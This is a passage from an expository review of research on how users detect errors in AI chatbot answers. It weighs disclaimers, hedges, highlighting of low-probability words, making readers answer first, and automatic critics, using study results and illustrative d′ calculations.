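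Courts have also refused to excuse people and companies that pass on AI errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian tribunal's ruling that Air Canada was responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts in several countries have treated invented citations in legal filings as a lawyer's failure to check.

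Even when errors are rare, occasional checks can show whether they remain rare. *When Should Users Check?* argues that as a system improves, the main purpose of checking shifts from catching errors to keeping trust calibrated. For example, a consultant might believe that her chatbot is wrong 3% of the time when the true rate is 20%. Checking 20 random answers would take her an hour. At a 3% error rate, she would probably find at most one error, but at 20% she could expect to find three or four.

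## Ways to help readers notice errors

The consultant can check 20 random answers to estimate how often her chatbot is wrong, but she still won't know which of its other answers contain errors. Researchers have tried to help readers find those errors by adding warnings, hedges, highlights and obstacles to the text.

A method for helping readers notice errors can make them more suspicious of everything or better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a reader spends three minutes checking each answer she doubts. The table gives invented figures for three cases.

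| | Wrong answers doubted (of 20) | Right answers doubted (of 80) | Time spent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 8 | 8 | 48 minutes | 1.0 |
| More suspicion | 12 | 18 | 90 minutes | 1.0 |
| Better discrimination | 12 | 8 | 60 minutes | 1.5 |

Both remedies catch four more errors. But general suspicion also adds ten false alarms and takes 42 extra minutes, while better discrimination takes 12.

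### Notices that the system can make mistakes

A notice that appears with every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones only if it leads them to read more carefully or look things up. The warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues seems to have done this, but the participants all had to rate the accuracy of every answer.

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a reminder to verify an AI tutor's answers in a database course at a Canadian university. The 199 participants answered a hard assignment question alone, then revised their answers with the help of a tutor built on GPT-4. For a random half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem".

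The tutor gave poor advice on this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 by revising their answers, yet their confidence in those answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. They had initially rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7.

Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others. Bo and colleagues conclude that the reminders improved performance, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with reminders also changed slightly fewer of their choices (1.04 compared with 1.26), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the advice was mostly bad, a student who ignored all of it would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminders helped students recognise bad advice or just made them less willing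 to take any.

Some students also saw the tutor's system prompt, the standing instructions for the model's behaviour. Seeing it did not prevent lower marks, but their confidence rose less than that of students who had read an unrelated text.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tried a similar notice on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2026). The pupils solved equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group read that Maddox "can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other was told only to read his messages carefully.

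The warned pupils asked for more hints than the other group, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but the groups did not differ reliably in error rate or time per step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made pupils more reflective or less sure of themselves. Because the warning was about Maddox, asking Maddox for more hints would be a poor way to check its help if it did make mistakes. Its hints were written in advance, so it made none, and the experiment therefore did not measure error detection.

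Both studies were short, and people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which also tested a disclaimer, compares this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings that are usually unfounded.

### Hedged answers

Putting a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" on only some answers could show readers which ones to doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". But similar phrases had quite different effects. Reliance was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

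Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, citing an experiment by Kim, Liao and co-authors (2024). In that experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. They could use the web, and all but one group also saw answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. Four of the eight AI answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems") in one group and an impersonal hedge ("It's unclear, but it seems") in another.

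The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one. The table shows the percentages of people's final answers that were correct, and the d′ calculated from them.

| AI answer | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.3 |
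| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.9 |

Within each group, people rejected more wrong answers when the system hedged, but they also rejected more right ones and were no better at telling the two apart. This makes sense because a randomly placed hedge gives readers a reason to doubt an answer without indicating whether it is wrong.

The comparison between groups is more favourable to hedges. People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. They did better on the questions the system got wrong and no worse on the others. They reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the rest, so the hedges may have helped by prompting people to find better information. The groups spent about the same time on each question, but the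 first-person group was less willing to use the system again.

A fourth group, which had no AI system, got 74.2% of the questions right and took 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 minutes for the group that saw unhedged AI answers. The AI system, which was wrong half the time, was worse than none. Hedging removed most of the harm but did not make the system useful.

Warren and colleagues tested other ways of showing confidence, including labels, percentages and wording. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. For participants who saw a confidence indicator, the researchers set it to high or low at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

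People rated answers randomly marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the mark affected people's judgement as much as whether the answer was right. The mark didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it had about the same effect on both.

These effects were small compared with the effect of learning whether the answer was right. Participants' trust fell by 1.42 points on average when they learned that the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Once they knew, the type of indicator no longer made a reliable difference.

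Both experiments used uninformative signals. Hedges that follow a model's actual confidence should work better, as they did in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, but users may still misread them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

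### Highlighting doubtful words

A long answer may contain one wrong figure among dozens of correct statements, and a hedge at the start does not show which figure is wrong. Highlighting is meant to show readers where such errors are, using the probabilities that a model calculates as it writes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), for example, coloured words red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%.

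Highlighting low-probability words in red can flag correct words and miss errors. A word's probability measures how predictable it is, and a word can be unpredictable simply because there are many good ways to say the same thing. If "pleasant", "lovely", "enjoyable" and "nice" fit a description of a walk equally well, and each has a probability of 25%, whichever one the model picks appears in red. If the same model gives a wrong date a probability of 90%, the date appears in ordinary type.

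*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of highlighting with 30 programmers who had to correct faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model. It compared code with no highlights, with highlights on low-probability parts, and with highlights on the parts that programmers were most likely to change. In one program, the low-probability highlights marked a function's name, which was unpredictable but not necessarily wrong, while the other highlights marked a "1" that should have been "-1".

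Highlighting words that the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting on a range of measures. Highlighting words that people were likely to change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits, which suggests that they became better at telling errors from correct text and not just more suspicious.

However, Vasconcelos and colleagues produced these better highlights by asking nine other programmers to correct the same code and recording their changes. The highlights therefore came close to marking in advance the places that needed correction. The experiment shows that accurate highlights are useful, but a commercial tool would have to predict errors in code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of programmers' everyday edits.

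Other studies have mainly measured trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more when reference numbers or shading linked its answer to a source. The researchers wrote the answer and its accuracy scores by hand, so the result does not show how well people would do with a real program's mistaken scores. Warren and colleagues report that, in other research, highlighting uncertain text made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

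### Making readers think first

Designers can also slow readers down, for example by making them wait for the advice or by withholding a direct recommendation. The idea is that people who have to think about a problem themselves will compare the advice with their own reasoning instead of just accepting it. Bo and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To trust or to think*, which reports that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI.

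*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared four ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the model's advice and then answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, one saw it with a disclaimer, one saw it with highlights, and the fourth saw advice that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, the fourth group's advice left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to finish it themselves.

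In a review of the research, Blanchard and colleagues write that all three remedies reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally did not improve appropriate reliance (accepting good advice and rejecting bad). In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

The experiment measured appropriate reliance by a ratio:

ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

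The measure counted only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Someone who follows 60% of good advice and 40% of bad has a good-to-bad ratio of 1.5. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad (the same d′), she might follow 37% of the good and 20% of the bad, which would raise her ratio to about 1.8. Suspicion alone can therefore improve this measure, which makes the lack of a general improvement more notable.

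All the participants, including those who saw ordinary advice, had to answer first, so the experiment did not test whether answering first helps. Answering first doesn't always prevent overreliance. The database students also answered first, and on average they still lost marks by revising their answers. The physicians who worked with CORA did the same, and they too sometimes gave up right answers.

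Thinking first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Bo and colleagues cite evidence that students learn more from a model's explanation if they try the problem before reading it. But extra effort affects how people respond to both good and bad advice, and it helps them tell the two apart only if they can judge the reasoning.

*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor that gives students practice in finding errors. In one of its two modes, the student gives instructions and the tutor deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to find. Students who expect a mistake in every program have good reason to look for one. A fair test of the training would need to measure whether they still look when they use an ordinary chatbot, which makes mistakes much less often.

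### Automatic critics

A second program, often another language model, can read an answer and point out possible errors to the user. It can judge whole claims instead of the probability of single words, but it also makes mistakes.

*HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model marks the facts in a question and highlights where its answer uses them. Because the highlights might lead people to accept wrong answers, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rate its confidence in each highlighted passage. It rated its confidence as low for 13.8% of the passages in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones.

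That difference is useful when half the answers are wrong, as in this test, but much less useful when errors are rare. If one answer in 20 were wrong and all answers had the same number of highlights, only about one in nine low-confidence ratings would fall in a wrong answer. The critic also checked only whether a passage was important and matched the question, so it could miss false statements about anything else.

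A critic can get better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones and still raise many more false alarms. When Park and colleagues told a model to look for missing premises, its d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 0.3 to 1.3, but it flagged half of the error-free explanations. Suppose this critic, which detects 90% of omissions, reads 1,000 explanations, 50 of which have an omission. It would correctly flag about 45 explanations and wrongly flag about 475. At three minutes each, a person would need 26 hours to check them all.

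| | Explanations to check | Omissions found | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 50 | – | 50 hours |
| Check what the critic flags | 520 | 45 | 475 | 26 hours |

Assuming the reader recognises every real omission she checks, using the critic saves her almost half the time but makes her miss five omissions. That could be worthwhile. However, she would find nothing wrong in about 11 of every 12 explanations it flagged, and she might start to ignore the flags.

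These figures describe critics working alone, but two of the experiments with physicians show how people use similar help. In one, physicians who saw traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's answers made better diagnoses. In the other, the program that rated Chinese translations helped physicians recognise the good ones but sometimes falsely reassured them about risky ones. A critic's failure to flag an error can therefore be as misleading as a false alarm.

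### What helps a novice

Novices struggle more than physicians with flagged passages because they often can't tell whether the flag is right or what the correct text would be. In their 2026 follow-up to the statistics study, Li and colleagues tested two chatbots designed for novices, one that gave shorter answers and one that always expressed uncertainty.

The shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies. Learners can find some of these without outside knowledge by comparing sentences in the answer, which is easier when there are fewer sentences. But they can't detect a wrong formula this way if the rest of the answer is consistent with it. They could have found such an error by using other resources, but the shorter answers did not lead them to use those resources more.

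Learners adopted fewer wrong answers with the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effect on what they learned was mixed. Because the chatbot hedged everything, learners couldn't use its hedges to tell which answers were wrong. A learner who rejects a wrong formula still doesn't know the right one. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible and that learners need help staying engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Like the earlier study, this one was quasi-experimental.

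The medical experiment by Kim, Liao and co-authors is more encouraging, because few of its participants could have judged the answers unaided. They did better with first-person hedges when they could also look things up. The participants without AI searched the web for 93% of the questions and did about as well. A warning may therefore help novices most by sending them to a reliable source. The links in the experiment with Theta also made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

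Some of the database students wanted the tutor to cite a textbook or course material so that they could verify its replies. Others preferred to leave the checking to someone else. Many trusted the tutor mainly because their instructor had approved it, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor and not the student.

A novice can also use a flag without knowing how to correct the error, as long as she can wait. A programmer can change a highlighted line and run the program again. A patient can't safely test a highlighted dose, but she can ask a pharmacist before taking the tablets.
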